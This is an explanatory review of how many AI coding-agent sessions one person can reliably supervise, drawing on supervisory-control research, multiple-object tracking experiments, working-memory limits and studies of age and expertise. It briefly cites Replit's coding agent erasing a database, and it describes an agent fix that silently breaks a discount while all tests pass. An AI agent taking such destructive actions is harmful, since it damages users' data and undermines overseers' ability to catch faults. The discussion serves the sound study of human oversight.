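# How many AI agent sessions one person can reliably oversee at once

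## What a supervisor of several AI agents has to do

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal in a series of steps, using a language model to choose each one. A person describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads files, runs commands and reads the results until it finishes or gets stuck. Since this can take anything from a minute to many hours, people now start more agents while the first is busy, and they remain responsible for the mistakes of all of them. How many agents one person can oversee before mistakes get through is a question for human factors, the field that studies how people and machines work together. Its researchers were asking similar questions about power plants, aircraft and robots long before language models existed.

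Foster (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." A programmer decides in advance what an ordinary program will do, so someone can inspect it before it runs. An agent decides what to do while it is running, based on its goal, its tools and whatever it comes across. Its supervisor therefore has no fixed script to compare it with and has to look at what it did. For this reason, Foster treats overseeing agents as a problem of allocating attention, whereas overseeing ordinary software mostly meant giving commands.

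### One developer, three sessions

An *agent session* is one running instance of an agent that works on its own task and reports to a person. Any sub-agents it starts belong to the same session unless the person has to follow them separately. The *supervisor* is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what the agents do wrong.

In an ordinary example from *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a developer opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One builds a feature for a website's pages, one fixes a bug on the site's server, and one writes tests. The bug session stops to ask for clarification while the other two keep going. Then the page session finishes, and the developer reviews the result and asks for a dark theme.

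This developer receives questions, requests for permission to do something risky, error messages, finished work and, bulkiest of all, a running log of what each agent is doing. Long and colleagues cite a measurement of coding agents that wrote 33.9 to 46.8 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. One session therefore writes six to nine times faster than its supervisor can read, and three sessions writing at once would together write roughly 19 to 26 times faster, so nobody reads the whole log. Sometimes the only signal is that nothing has happened for a while, such as when a deployment that should take three minutes is still running after ten.

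Some errors produce no warning. Suppose the bug is a wrong discount in a web shop. The bug session corrects the discount for new customers, but its fix breaks the discount for returning ones. The test session has written no test for returning customers, so every test passes, both sessions report success, and the developer sees the same thing on screen as if the work were correct.

### Noticing, remembering, judging and intervening

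The supervisor's first job is to notice when a session needs something. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran sessions in parallel, and found that they turned their heads between windows and watched for a spinner to stop. Sometimes they discovered that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question. Requests for clarification and error reports needed the quickest response, but these developers also missed them most consistently. A missed signal wastes time if the agent is merely waiting, and is a worse problem if the agent has misunderstood the task and is still working.

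A supervisor has to remember which session is which, and this takes effort. Someone who loses track can answer an agent's question with the wrong task in mind. One of the 14 described concentrating on the details in one window and then being unable to remember, or even find, what they had told the agent in another. Seven of them kept written notes of decisions and results so that they could pick up a session again.

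Judging the work usually takes longer. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who found code harder to check when they had not written it. They also had to check it again after every repair, because the agent might have changed something else. Many took shortcuts. They read the agent's plan and assumed that the work matched it, they skimmed, or they took passing tests as proof that the code was right. In the web shop, relying on passing tests would miss the broken discount. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of work, which may well be true, but the shortcuts miss the same faults whether or not they are necessary.

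Finally, the supervisor has to fix the problem. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers and found that they either prompted the agent again or, when it was quicker, made the correction themselves. Correcting an agent mid-run can be harder. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that a redirected agent "doesn't get back on track", so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start over.

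These jobs don't grow in the same way. Every extra session makes noticing and remembering harder, even if its agent does nothing wrong. The supervisor has more to judge when the agents return more finished work, and has to intervene more when they go wrong more often. Two people with five sessions each may therefore have very different workloads.

### Supervisory control and situation awareness

Engineers call this kind of work *supervisory control*. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) use the term for a person who starts, monitors and occasionally adjusts a process while a computer controls it from moment to moment. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the experience. They make small adjustments at very short intervals while monitoring, give new instructions after intervening,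 and apply what they learned to the next plan after a longer delay. In a later list, in *Automation*, Sheridan adds a separate step for diagnosis between monitoring and intervening, because a supervisor can see that something is wrong without knowing what it is. The 1984 account already describes one supervisor "fanning out" over many automatic subsystems. Robotics researchers later turned this idea into a measure called fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working effectively. Sheridan and Hennessy also note that the supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, and might be unable to weigh it all even with complete information.

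The supervisor needs *situation awareness*. Endsley's standard definition from 1988, which appears in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the web shop, the developer perceives that the bug session has stopped. Understanding means knowing that it is waiting to hear whether returning customers get the discount. Projection means seeing that the test session, which is still running, is about to write tests based on its own guess at the same rule. A coloured status light supplies the first level and not much of the other two. Projection can also get harder faster than the number of sessions rises, because sessions affect each other. Three sessions make three pairs that might conflict, and six make fifteen. To avoid such conflicts, 11 of the 14 developers whom Long and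 colleagues interviewed divided up the work so that their agents would not touch each other's output.

### Four forms of oversight

Sheridan's cycle needs some adjustment for AI agents. Park and colleagues asked their 19 developers to draw diagrams of how they supervised, and the diagrams included two stages that Sheridan had folded into monitoring or left out. One was waiting, when the agent works and the developer does something else (supervising another agent, or in one case watching YouTube). The other was reviewing finished work. The number of sessions a person can take on depends greatly on whether they watch, wait or review, and there are four main ways to arrange supervision.

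In *continuous watching* the supervisor follows the agents' work as it happens. This offers the best chance of stopping a mistake before the agent builds on it, but it takes constant attention, even during long stretches when nothing is wrong. While reading one session's log, the supervisor isn't watching the others. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched in this way, and most never set out to read an agent's reasoning. They suspect this is because the developers handed over small tasks that agents finished quickly. That explanation may not apply to longer runs. In Reddit discussions from the summer of 2026, Park and colleagues found a developer whose agents ran "for days without interruption", which is longer than anyone can watch continuously.

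*Action approval* means that the agent stops and asks before certain actions, such as deleting a file or sending an email. The agent cannot take the risky step while it waits, so a slow answer usually causes only a delay. But the agent determines when it interrupts, and the supervisor has to remember the task well enough to answer sensibly. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If it handled 40 items an hour and each approval took a minute, one agent would occupy its supervisor for 40 minutes of every hour, and two would require 80. Baum and colleagues conclude that approving every action defeats the purpose of having an agent. Approving only a few dangerous kinds of action is more practical, provided that somebody has picked the right kinds and the supervisor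 still reads the requests.

With *review of results*, the supervisor checks finished work before anyone uses it. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews talked about this form most. One advantage when overseeing several sessions is that finished work can wait until the supervisor has time. But nearly all the effort goes into judging the work, and the supervisor may skim when the queue is long. Review also comes too late to prevent actions that affect the outside world during the agent's run, such as when Replit's coding agent erased a database, an example Dhanorkar and colleagues mention.

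The last form is *management by exception*, in which agents proceed unless an alarm or the supervisor stops them. Baum and colleagues describe conditions that a person might set in advance, such as tripwires or a level of uncertainty above which the agent must hand the matter over. Much of the work therefore happens early, when someone has to think of what could go wrong and write it down. Sessions then need almost no attention in quiet periods, so this form seems suited to supervising very large numbers of them. But some failures, such as the broken discount, set off no alarm, and when an alarm does sound, the supervisor may know little about that session and has to work out what has happened before acting.

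In practice people mix the four. The developer with three sessions might approve each change to the customer database, review the new page line by line, and leave the test session alone unless it reports an error. Dhanorkar and colleagues also count setting limits for an agent and planning the task with it as oversight, because both can prevent faults that the supervisor would otherwise have to find.

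### What counts as reliable oversight

*Reliable oversight* means catching an agreed share of faults early enough to prevent the harm, at a stated number of sessions. Both the share and the timing matter. Suppose the supervisor corrects a fault after a delay *d*, and the fault would do its harm after a time *h*. The supervisor has caught it only if *d* is smaller than *h*. With *N* sessions running, reliability is then

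*R*(*N*) = faults caught in time ÷ all faults that occurred,

and the number of sessions one person can oversee is the largest *N* at which *R*(*N*) still reaches the agreed share.

For example, suppose three sessions produce 40 faults in a month and the developer finds 38 of them, but three of those 38 only after customers have paid the wrong price. The developer caught 35 of the 40 in time, or 87.5 percent. The time available depends on the fault. An ugly button can wait for the review, but a command that deletes customer records may leave only a few seconds. The agreed share also varies, since a team might accept 80 percent for a prototype but require far more for payments. The total number of faults is hard to establish because nobody knows how many silent errors a supervisor has missed. A researcher who wants to measure *R* therefore usually has to plant known errors and count how many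 the supervisor finds.

The number of sessions a person can oversee reliably is different from the amount of work that gets done or the number of sessions they can start, which is limited mainly by money and patience. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a tool for planning and monitoring parallel sessions and compared their work with and without it on short coding tasks. With the tool, the developers completed tickets at a 63 percent higher rate and supervised on average one more agent at peak. Their sense of control and their own ratings of how well they could redirect the agents did not improve significantly. Neither the ticket count nor these self-reports measure how many faults the developers caught, since a person can feel in control while missing a great deal, and a developer who closes more tickets may be catching as many faults as before or letting more of them through.

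In its *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), which draws on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, Microsoft proposed a new measure for organisations called the "human-agent ratio". It tells leaders to ask how many agents each role or task needs, and how many people are needed to guide them. Microsoft warns that having too few agents per person wastes capacity, while having too many leaves people unable to exercise judgement properly, exposes the business to risk and burns out staff. It calls the right ratio "task-specific" but gives no number for any task, and doesn't specify what share of mistakes a person overseeing the right number of agents should catch.

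## Laboratory limits on following several things at once

Microsoft put no figure on its human-agent ratio. Experimental psychology has had a candidate since 1988, when research suggested that people can follow about four moving objects at once. The figure comes from *multiple-object tracking*, a laboratory task in which people follow several moving targets among identical *distractors*, items that compete for attention but do not matter to the task. Psychologists still disagree about what makes the task hard, and whether the figure is relevant to AI agents depends on the answer.

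### A tracking trial, step by step

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten identical plus signs on a screen. Between one and five of them flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. All ten signs then moved for 7 to 15 seconds, changing speed and direction at random every few hundred milliseconds. The students had to follow the targets by attention alone, keeping their eyes on a small square in the middle of the screen while a device monitored their gaze. At some point, a white square replaced one of the signs for about a twelfth of a second. The students had to press a key if that sign was a target and do nothing otherwise.

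Nothing on the screen at that moment distinguished a target from a distractor. The targets were simply the signs that had flashed at the start, so a student who lost track of one for an instant could only guess where it had gone.

With five targets, the students responded correctly to 85.6 percent of the target flashes. They missed more as the number of targets rose, with individual miss rates of 0 to 8 percent for one target and 6 to 28 percent for five. People who can "track five objects" therefore still miss about one signal in seven in a 15-second trial. If a team required 95 percent accuracy, as it might for faults in its payment system, each person would have to track fewer than five targets.

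Pylyshyn and Storm designed a second experiment to rule out the possibility that the students followed one target at a time and jumped quickly between them. Eleven graduate students tracked four targets among eight faster signs, with another sign always close to each target, and scored 87 percent. Pylyshyn and Storm also simulated a single focus of attention that visited the targets in turn and, at each stop, picked the object nearest to that target's last recorded position. Moving at the fastest speed anyone had reported for human attention, the simulation would have scored below 8 percent, or below 20 percent if it also predicted where each target was heading.

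Pylyshyn and Storm concluded that people follow several objects in parallel. In their theory, vision has a small, fixed set of pointers that stick to objects as they move, like fingers resting on them. Later experiments repeatedly showed a limit of about four objects, so a fixed set of about four pointers seemed a natural explanation.

### Why the limit is not fixed at four

Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, set the number of targets and let participants find the speed, rather than setting the speed and counting how many targets people could follow. Sixteen green circles moved around the screen, and between one and eight of them were targets. Participants used the arrow keys to speed the circles up until they could only just follow every target for about five seconds. In a second session, they tracked at the speeds they had chosen and were right about 94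 percent of the time regardless of the number of targets, so they had judged their limits well.

If people had four independent pointers, the fastest manageable speed should stay level from one target to four and fall after that. It fell with every added target, starting with a drop of 30 percent from one to two. The fall followed the logarithm of the number of targets and reached zero at about eight, which amounts roughly to

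*v*(*n*) = *v*(1) × (1 − log *n* ÷ log 8),

where *v*(*n*) is the fastest speed at which a person can follow *n* targets. On this line, four targets have to move at about a third of the speed that a person can manage with one. People could follow eight objects if they crawled, and only one if it moved fast enough. Alvarez and Franconeri inferred that people divide a limited resource among the targets, so that each extra target leaves less for the others.

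Close encounters between objects could also explain these results. Faster objects cover more ground, so they pass near other objects more often, and people may lose track of them when they do. Franconeri later took this view himself and argued that interference between neighbouring objects explains the whole limit. In his account, each target has a zone of suppression around it, and targets disturb each other when their zones overlap. If the objects stayed far enough apart, people could follow any number of them as fast as they could follow one. His group tested this by making objects circle slowly for a long time or quickly for a short time, so that they covered the same distance and had the same number of close encounters. Accuracy stayed about the same except at the highest speed, where it dropped slightly.

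Holcombe and Chen (2011), in *Exhausting attentional tracking resources with a single fast-moving object*, tested the interference account with objects that never came near each other. Discs circled the centre of the screen on two rings, and participants followed either one disc or two, one on each ring. Adding the second target lowered the fastest manageable speed by an average of 0.46 revolutions per second, and the distance between the rings made no difference. When they kept the distance travelled constant, as Franconeri had, the speed limit still fell from 1.63 revolutions per second to 1.14. This was again a drop of 30 percent, even though the displays were very different.

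Holcombe and Chen also calculated the expected score of someone who followed only one of the two targets and guessed when asked about the other. At slow speeds the participants easily beat this score. At high speeds they did no better, and in the second experiment they did worse, perhaps because they split a resource that was only enough for one target and so lost both. Each of these experiments had only six participants, including Holcombe and Chen themselves, but the main results held without their data.

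### Two halves of the visual field

The limit also depends on where the targets are. *Independent Resources for Attentional Tracking in the Left and Right Visual Hemifields* (Alvarez and Cavanagh, 2005) found that people could follow twice as many targets when the targets were split between the left and right halves of the visual field as when they were all on one side. Each half of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, and each seems to have its own tracking capacity. The familiar limit of four targets may therefore be two on each side.

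Later work mostly supports this. Chen, Howe and Holcombe (2013), in *Resource demands of object tracking and differential allocation of the resource*, found that adding targets on the same side of the visual field lowered the speed limit for tracking, while adding them on the other side did not significantly lower it. When the targets moved slowly, though, adding a second target on the same side had little effect. Hudson, Howe and Little (2012), in *Hemifield Effects in Multiple Identity Tracking*, found that splitting targets between the two sides helped less when people also had to remember which target was which.

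This does not mean that a supervisor can double their capacity by putting half of the windows on each side of a screen. "Left" and "right" here mean left and right of where the eyes are pointing, and participants in these experiments had to look at the centre. A supervisor looks at whatever they are reading, so what counts as left and right changes every time they turn to another window.

### Slots, a shared resource or interference

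The three theories lead to different advice. If people have a fixed number of slots, only reducing the number of items will help. If they divide one resource among the items, making each item less demanding should also help. If neighbouring items interfere with each other, spacing them out should help.

In *Multiple Object Tracking*, a review of the evidence, Holcombe (2023) rejects the common belief that people can track no more than four or five objects. The number varies widely with the display, and performance in any one display declines gradually rather than collapsing at a particular number. Both findings count against the idea that people have a fixed number of tracking slots. He accepts that crowding and speed each limit tracking, as do distractors that pass through a place soon after a target has left it. In one experiment, people could not follow three targets if objects visited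 each location more than three times a second, even when the objects moved fairly slowly. It is unclear which of these limits sets the number of objects people can track in a typical display.

Holcombe ran several of the experiments that support a shared resource, so he is not a neutral judge, but he doesn't claim that the theory is fully established. In a conference paper of the same year, *The Hemisphere-specific Processing Linking Visual Perception to Cognition*, he writes that there is no clear evidence for slots, but that nobody has settled whether people divide a resource among all the targets at once or switch it rapidly between them. Chen and colleagues also accept that interference contributes to the limit in ordinary displays, where objects pass very close together. The best-supported position is therefore that a finite resource and interference both matter, and that neither sets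 a fixed number of targets a person can follow.

### Knowing which target is which

A supervisor usually needs to know which session is which, such as which one is fixing the discount, and not only which sessions are theirs. Pylyshyn expected his pointers to carry this information, since following an object over time seems to require treating it as the same individual throughout. In *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* (2004), he gave each target an identity, such as a number or a starting corner, and asked people to recall it at the end. They did poorly even for targets they had followed successfully.

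Using numbers that vanish at the start of a trial may be an unfair test, so *Tracking unique objects* (Horowitz, Klieger and colleagues, 2007) used cartoon animals that stayed visible while they moved. In the main version, eight animals, four of them targets, wandered among twenty cactuses for 13 to 20 seconds and then disappeared behind them. Participants had to click on all the cactuses that hid targets, or answer a question such as "Where is the zebra?"

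Since people can score points by guessing, Horowitz and colleagues estimated how many animals they had really followed. For the question about all the targets they used

*P* = *k* + (*t* − *k*)² ÷ (*a* − *k*),

where *P* is the average number of correct clicks, *k* the number of animals followed, *t* the number of targets and *a* the number of cactuses. Someone who follows three of the four targets has one click left to guess with, and 17 cactuses to choose from. They would average 3 + 1/17, or about 3.06 correct clicks, so guessing helps very little. A similar formula covers the question about a single animal.

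In the first experiment, people knew where 2.9 targets were, but when asked to locate a named one, they performed as if they were following only 1.6. Across the whole series, capacity was 2.3 to 3.4 animals when people were asked where all the targets were, and 1.4 to 2.6 when they were asked where a particular one was. The gap remained when participants did not know in advance which question was coming, so it was not just a result of preparing differently for each. Knowing where the targets are seems to be easier than knowing which is which, even when they are animals as distinctive as a zebra.

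People can lose track of several objects even when the objects move slowly. Holcombe's review describes a shell game in which people had to remember which shell hid a ball of a particular colour while the experimenter swapped pairs of shells once a second. After four swaps, they were right 95 percent of the time with two shells and 80 percent of the time with three.

The ability to predict what objects will do may fail with even fewer targets. According to Holcombe, people track better when objects move predictably, but the benefit seems to disappear beyond one or two targets. He warns that the predictable objects in these experiments were also easier to tell apart, so the role of prediction is uncertain. If the finding is right, a person may still know where several things are after losing the ability to say what each will do next, which resembles the problem with situation awareness.

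### Four items in working memory

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, such as the first half of a sum while they work out the second. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated its capacity at about four chunks when people can't rehearse the items or combine them into larger groups. A chunk is anything a person remembers as a single unit. For example, someone who knows of the FBI can remember the letters F, B and I as one chunk instead of three.

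Alvarez and Franconeri mention this estimate as one reason researchers found a fixed limit of four in tracking so plausible. But memory researchers dispute the number too. *Resource Limitations in Visual Cognition*, by Liverence and Franconeri, contrasts the classic view that people can attend to or remember at most three or four objects with newer work in which there is no fixed maximum, and people spread a continuous resource more thinly as the number of objects grows. On the newer view, someone given a fifth item still remembers all five, but less precisely.

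Tracking and memory seem to be at least partly separate, so finding a limit of four in both doesn't mean that one result confirms the other. Dividing targets between the left and right visual fields helps tracking a great deal, but Holcombe notes that it helps visual memory only slightly, and some researchers find no memory benefit at all.

### Distractors, crowding and load

Items that people are supposed to ignore also use up capacity. When Horowitz and colleagues removed the distractors and made all eight animals targets, people knew the locations of 5.8 of them, compared with about 3.4 in similar experiments with four targets and four distractors. Part of the increase is an artefact, because nobody can score above four when there are only four targets. But trials in which people followed fewer than four animals also became rarer, which the artefact can't explain. Horowitz and colleagues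 suggest that ignoring distractors takes effort that could otherwise go into tracking. Removing the distractors hardly changed the number of animals people could locate by name, which was 2.6.

Similar neighbours cause a more specific problem called *crowding*. An object that is easy to recognise on its own becomes a jumble when other things are close to it, especially away from the centre of gaze. Holcombe and Chen use the standard rule of thumb that crowding occurs when the gap between objects is less than about half the object's distance from the point where the eyes are looking. An object ten degrees to the side therefore needs about five degrees of clear space around it, where a degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. A supervisor can see this by looking at one window and trying to read a small status label in a row of similar labels at the edge of the screen.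 They can fix it by looking straight at the label, which participants in the tracking experiments weren't allowed to do.

How much distractors interfere also depends on what else the person is doing. The psychologist Nilli Lavie found that two kinds of load have opposite effects. In a typical experiment, people look for one of two letters and press a matching key while trying to ignore another letter off to the side, which slows them down if it goes with the wrong key. When Lavie raised the *perceptual load* by surrounding the target with similar-looking letters, the distractor had much less effect, apparently because the search left no spare capacity to perceive it. The distractor slowed people more when she and her colleagues raised the *memory load* by having them remember several digits during the task. She argues that people need working memory to keep track of what matters, so they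 are worse at ignoring everything else when it is full.

Less distraction isn't always better for someone supervising agents, because a question from another session may matter, whereas the letter at the side in the experiments never did. Load theory would predict that a developer absorbed in a dense code change is less likely to notice that question, and that a developer trying to remember details from several sessions is more easily distracted by irrelevant things, such as a chat message. Both predictions are reasonable guesses rather than findings about supervisors, because the evidence comes from letter tasks that take about a second, while supervising agents lasts all day.

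### Do the limits apply to agent sessions?

Inferring a limit of four agents from these experiments requires three assumptions: people can follow about four objects, following a session uses the same capacity as following an object, and one session takes up about as much of that capacity as one object. The first does not hold as a general rule, since the number of objects people could follow ranged from one to eight within a single experiment. The other two also go wrong, but in different directions.

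A session doesn't move around the screen, so the supervisor avoids the central difficulty of the tracking task. The discount session, for example, stays in its own window, probably with its name at the top. But people can still attend to only a limited number of stationary objects. Scimeca and Franconeri, in *Selecting and tracking multiple objects*, describe shared limits on selecting stationary objects and tracking moving ones, including limits on capacity and crowding. Alvarez and Franconeri cite an experiment in which people could keep their attention on only two or three stationary locations when these were close together, and up to six or seven when they were far apart.

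Labels are a better reason to expect a higher limit. Holcombe argues that the tracking process also selects stationary objects, but only when location distinguishes the relevant ones from the rest. If the relevant objects have a distinctive colour, people can use a different kind of attention that works across the whole visual field. A supervisor who looks for a red "waiting" label doesn't have to monitor eight windows in case one changes. The later section on interface design covers how much such displays help in practice.

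Unlike a student who lost track of a plus sign, a developer who loses track of a session can return to its window and scroll up. The cartoon-animal experiment gives some idea of how much this helps. People followed 3.1 animals when every animal looked different and 2.5 when all of them looked the same, and the advantage disappeared when each target had an identical twin among the distractors. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that distinctive looks help people find a target again after losing it. Rereading a log should help for the same reason, and probably by more, since a log also records what happened in the meantime. But the supervisor has to realise that they have missed something, rereading takes time, and it comes too late if the agent has already deleted the customer records.

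But a session is harder to follow than a dot because it has more than a position to keep track of. It has a goal, a plan, a set of changed files and several assumptions that the agent may never have mentioned. Holcombe argues that people can follow several positions in parallel but generally have to attend to objects one at a time to learn what colour is at which position. He contrasts tracking with long division, where nobody can do two problems at once. Reading an agent's log and judging whether its reasoning makes sense is much more like long division. For this work, the laboratory findings suggest a limit of one session at a time, and even one session produces text faster than its supervisor can read it.

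The working memory limit needs a similar correction. Suppose the agent fixing the web shop's discount asks whether returning customers should get it too. To answer well, the developer might need to remember the old rule, the new rule, how the shop recognises a returning customer, and what the test session has assumed. That is four chunks from two sessions. An experienced developer might remember "the old discount system" as one chunk, and can write the rest down. The limit therefore applies to how many facts a person can compare at once, and a person can have far more sessions open than that. It matters most for faults that a supervisor can see only by comparing two sessions, such as the broken discount that no test covered.

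The laboratory tasks also differ greatly from supervision in how long people have to concentrate and what they are looking for. The trials lasted seconds, and participants knew that a question or a flash was coming. A supervisor may wait hours for a fault that produces no visible signal. Tracking eight windows perfectly would not help the supervisor notice wrong code in one of them if the tests passed. Most participants were also students or people in their twenties and thirties, and age changes these results, as the next section describes.

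The number four is a warning about only the part of the job that requires keeping several similar, changing things in mind at once. With no labels and no chance to look back, people often make mistakes when following more than a handful of things, and they begin to lose speed or accuracy at the second. An organisation cannot use the number to decide how many agents to give each employee. Someone who has to read every log as it is written cannot keep up with even one agent. If the agents' finished work can wait in a queue, one person might have twenty sessions and still attend to only one at a time, and nothing in the tracking experiments rules that out.

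## How age and individual differences change the limits

The limit of about four moving objects comes mostly from experiments on students, and older people usually track fewer. Trick, Perl and Sethi (2005), in *Age-Related Differences in Multiple-Object Tracking*, compared two groups with average ages of 19 and 73. Participants had to follow one to four of ten items moving around a screen. On average, the younger adults could follow four and the older adults about three. When the items stood still, everyone in both groups correctly reported the positions of all the targets, so the older participants' difficulty involved movement.

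### One target fewer, or the same number more slowly

Legault, Allard and Faubert (2013), in *Healthy Older Observers Show Equivalent Perceptual-Cognitive Training Benefits to Young Adults*, varied the speed of a tracking task to test whether older people always lose one item from their capacity. Ten younger adults (average age 27) and ten older ones (average age 66) watched nine balls bounce around a virtual room for ten seconds, then had to identify all three or four of their targets. The balls sped up after each correct answer and slowed down after each mistake, until the participant was right about half the time.

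Nine of the ten older adults could follow four balls, but only at lower speeds than the younger group. Adding the fourth ball also reduced the speed they could follow by a larger proportion, and they managed three balls about as well as the younger adults managed four. At the slow speed where every test began, the older group got 89 percent of four-ball trials right and the younger group 90 percent. The tenth older participant could not follow even three balls at very low speed. Legault and colleagues excluded this person as an outlier, which is defensible but makes the older group look slightly better than it was.

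The decline with age seems to be gradual. In *A common signal-strength factor limits awareness and precise knowledge*, Wiegand, Utochkin and colleagues (2026) measured how many moving objects people could locate precisely and how many they had only a rough idea about. Both numbers fell linearly between the ages of 18 and 76. In their models, most of this decline comes from a weaker mental signal for each object, which makes objects harder to tell apart. If they are right, capacity doesn't drop suddenly at any particular age, so any age limit for supervisors would be arbitrary.

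### General slowing and distraction

Older people might lose track of targets because they do everything more slowly, in which case they need more time, or because distractors get in their way more, in which case they need a less cluttered screen.

There is some evidence that older adults have a specific problem with distractors, beyond general slowing. *Effects of Aging and Distractors on Detection of Redundant Visual Targets* reports a letter-detection experiment in which older adults took about 15 percent longer to respond than younger adults, with or without distractors. People generally respond faster when a display contains two targets instead of one, and this benefit was larger for the older group only when distractors were present. Slowing alone should have had the same effect in both conditions.

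But most tests of ignoring irrelevant information don't show a general decline with age. Souza, Frischkorn and Oberauer, in *Older yet Sharp*, gave 11 tasks to 172 younger and 174 older adults and found no general loss in the ability to focus attention. *A comprehensive study of cognitive control in healthy aging* compared young adults with people in their sixties, seventies and eighties. The older groups were slower and more often failed to respond when they should have, but the young adults more often pressed the button when they should have held back, and misleading information disrupted them more. *Flanker interference at both stimulus and response levels decreases with age* measured how much irrelevant neighbouring items disrupt a response. This disruption also shrank with age, although the size of the effect varied a lot between similar studies.

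Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagree about whether people get worse at withholding a response as they age. According to the comprehensive study, earlier meta-analyses found a decline in this ability but not in resisting interference. However, *Age differences in sustained attention tasks*, a meta-analysis of a test in which people respond to nearly everything and must occasionally stop themselves, found that older adults were slower but better at stopping, possibly because they respond more cautiously. A cautious supervisor would take longer over each approval request but might approve fewer dangerous ones by reflex.

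A narrower problem with distractors could explain why older people do worse at tracking in particular. Holcombe, Tuladhar and colleagues (2026), in *Aging and Visual Attention*, kept moving objects far apart so they could not crowd each other. The limit on tracking was how soon a distractor passed through a place that a target had just left. Older adults needed substantially longer gaps than undergraduates, though the two groups did similarly well on a reasoning test. Holcombe and colleagues suggest that distractors stay active in older people's minds for longer. They also re-analysed a large 2022 study, which had reported that the ability to shift attention improves until people are well into their seventies, and traced that finding to a coding error.

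There is good evidence that older adults are slower in general, fairly good evidence that they have trouble with distractors that closely follow a target in time, and weak evidence that they broadly fail to ignore distractions. The trouble with closely timed distractors should rarely arise with agent sessions, because each session stays in its own window. Slowing still matters because every log and request takes time to read.

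### Holding several tasks in mind

Memory is probably a bigger concern for a supervisor than tracking. *Age-Related Change in Visual Working Memory* (Brockmole and Logie, 2013) tested 55,753 people aged 8 to 75. Performance peaked at age 20 and then fell steeply and linearly, and 55-year-olds remembered what they had just seen less well than eight- and nine-year-olds. Most of the change was in how much people could hold in memory. Older adults also had slightly more difficulty remembering which features belonged together, the kind of difficulty that leads a developer to answer one session's question while thinking of another session's task.

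Those 55-year-olds nevertheless hold jobs that no nine-year-old could do, so a memory score alone is a poor measure of competence. The scores do suggest that older supervisors should gain more from written notes and labels. Age may also affect a second task before it affects the main one. *Cognition and Flight Performance in Older Pilots* (Hardy and Parasuraman, 1997), a research review, found that age differences in flight performance showed up most clearly in communication with air traffic control, which pilots have to fit in around flying the aircraft.

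### Whether expertise compensates

Hardy and Parasuraman concluded that flying experience does not change the decline in pilots' mental abilities, except possibly their skill at dividing time between tasks. The best-known evidence that experience can protect job performance as people age comes from air traffic controllers, who have to keep many aircraft apart at once. Controllers must retire at 56 in the United States but can work until 65 in Canada. Ashley Nunes and Arthur Kramer used this difference to study Canadian controllers aged 53 to 64, along with controllers aged 20 to 27 and people in both age groups who had never done the job.

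*Older air traffic controllers perform as well as young on job-related tasks*, from the University of Illinois News Bureau, reports that older and younger controllers did equally well on simulations of their work. Older people without air traffic control experience did significantly worse on the same simulations, so the work does get harder with age. Experience did not help on simple memory and decision tasks unrelated to air traffic, where the older controllers were slower than the young ones and resembled other people their age.

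Kramer's explanation is that decades of knowledge make up for slower reactions and poorer memory. That is plausible, but the controllers still working at 60 may also be the ones who were always best at the job. *How Life Experience Shapes Cognitive Control Strategies* (Arbula, Capizzi and colleagues, 2016) gives some support to this second possibility. The study tested trainee controllers and university students before and after the controllers' training. Even before the training, the trainees were better at keeping two sets of task rules ready and were less affected by interference.

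American data are less reassuring about the oldest controllers. Heil (1999), in *An Investigation of the Relationship Between Chronological Age and Indicators of Job Performance*, analysed 828 controllers' scores on a two-hour test of realistic traffic problems. Average scores rose from 189.1 for those aged 31 or younger to 193.4 for those aged 38 to 43, then dropped to 178.5 for those aged 50 or over. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around the average, was 14.3, so the oldest group scored about one standard deviation below the highest-scoring group. But the oldest group contained only 30 people, and the test didn't use the controllers' own sectors of airspace, so their local knowledge couldn't help them. Across the whole sample, a curve based on age explained just 4 percent of the variation in scores.

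Records of real errors show a different pattern. Broach and Schroeder (2005), in *Relationship of Air Traffic Control Specialist Age to En Route Operational Errors*, examined the age and experience of the controllers responsible for 3,054 cases in which aircraft came too close to each other or to an obstacle. The odds of involvement in an error were 1.02 times as high for controllers aged 56 or over as for younger ones, which is practically no difference. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 1.64, so the data are consistent with anything from a large advantage to a serious disadvantage for older controllers. Broach and Schroeder also had no detailed record of how busy each controller was. If older controllers worked quieter sectors, they had fewer chances to make a mistake.

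These studies suggest that expertise helps most on tasks that closely resemble the job. A programmer with 30 years' experience should therefore keep an advantage in judging an agent's code, which draws on what they already know. They have had much less practice at remembering what six agents are doing, because supervising AI agents is new work.

### Differences between people of the same age

People of the same age also differ a great deal. In Pylyshyn and Storm's original tracking experiment, the worst student missed more than four times as many signals as the best when following five targets. Assigning these two students the same number of sessions because they were the same age would be a mistake.

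Gaming accounts for some of the variation. *Are videogame training gains specific or general?* describes work by Green and Bavelier in which experienced action-game players tracked about two more objects than non-players. That is twice the gap between the 19-year-olds and the 73-year-olds in Trick and colleagues' experiment. Good trackers might enjoy action games more, so Green and Bavelier also had non-players spend 30 hours on one, *Unreal Tournament*. They became more accurate at tracking more than four targets, while a comparison group that played *Tetris* did not improve. Radar operators and officer cadets also track better than untrained people, according to *Transfer of Learning between Hemifields in Multiple Object Tracking*, but people who already tracked well may have been more likely to enter those roles.

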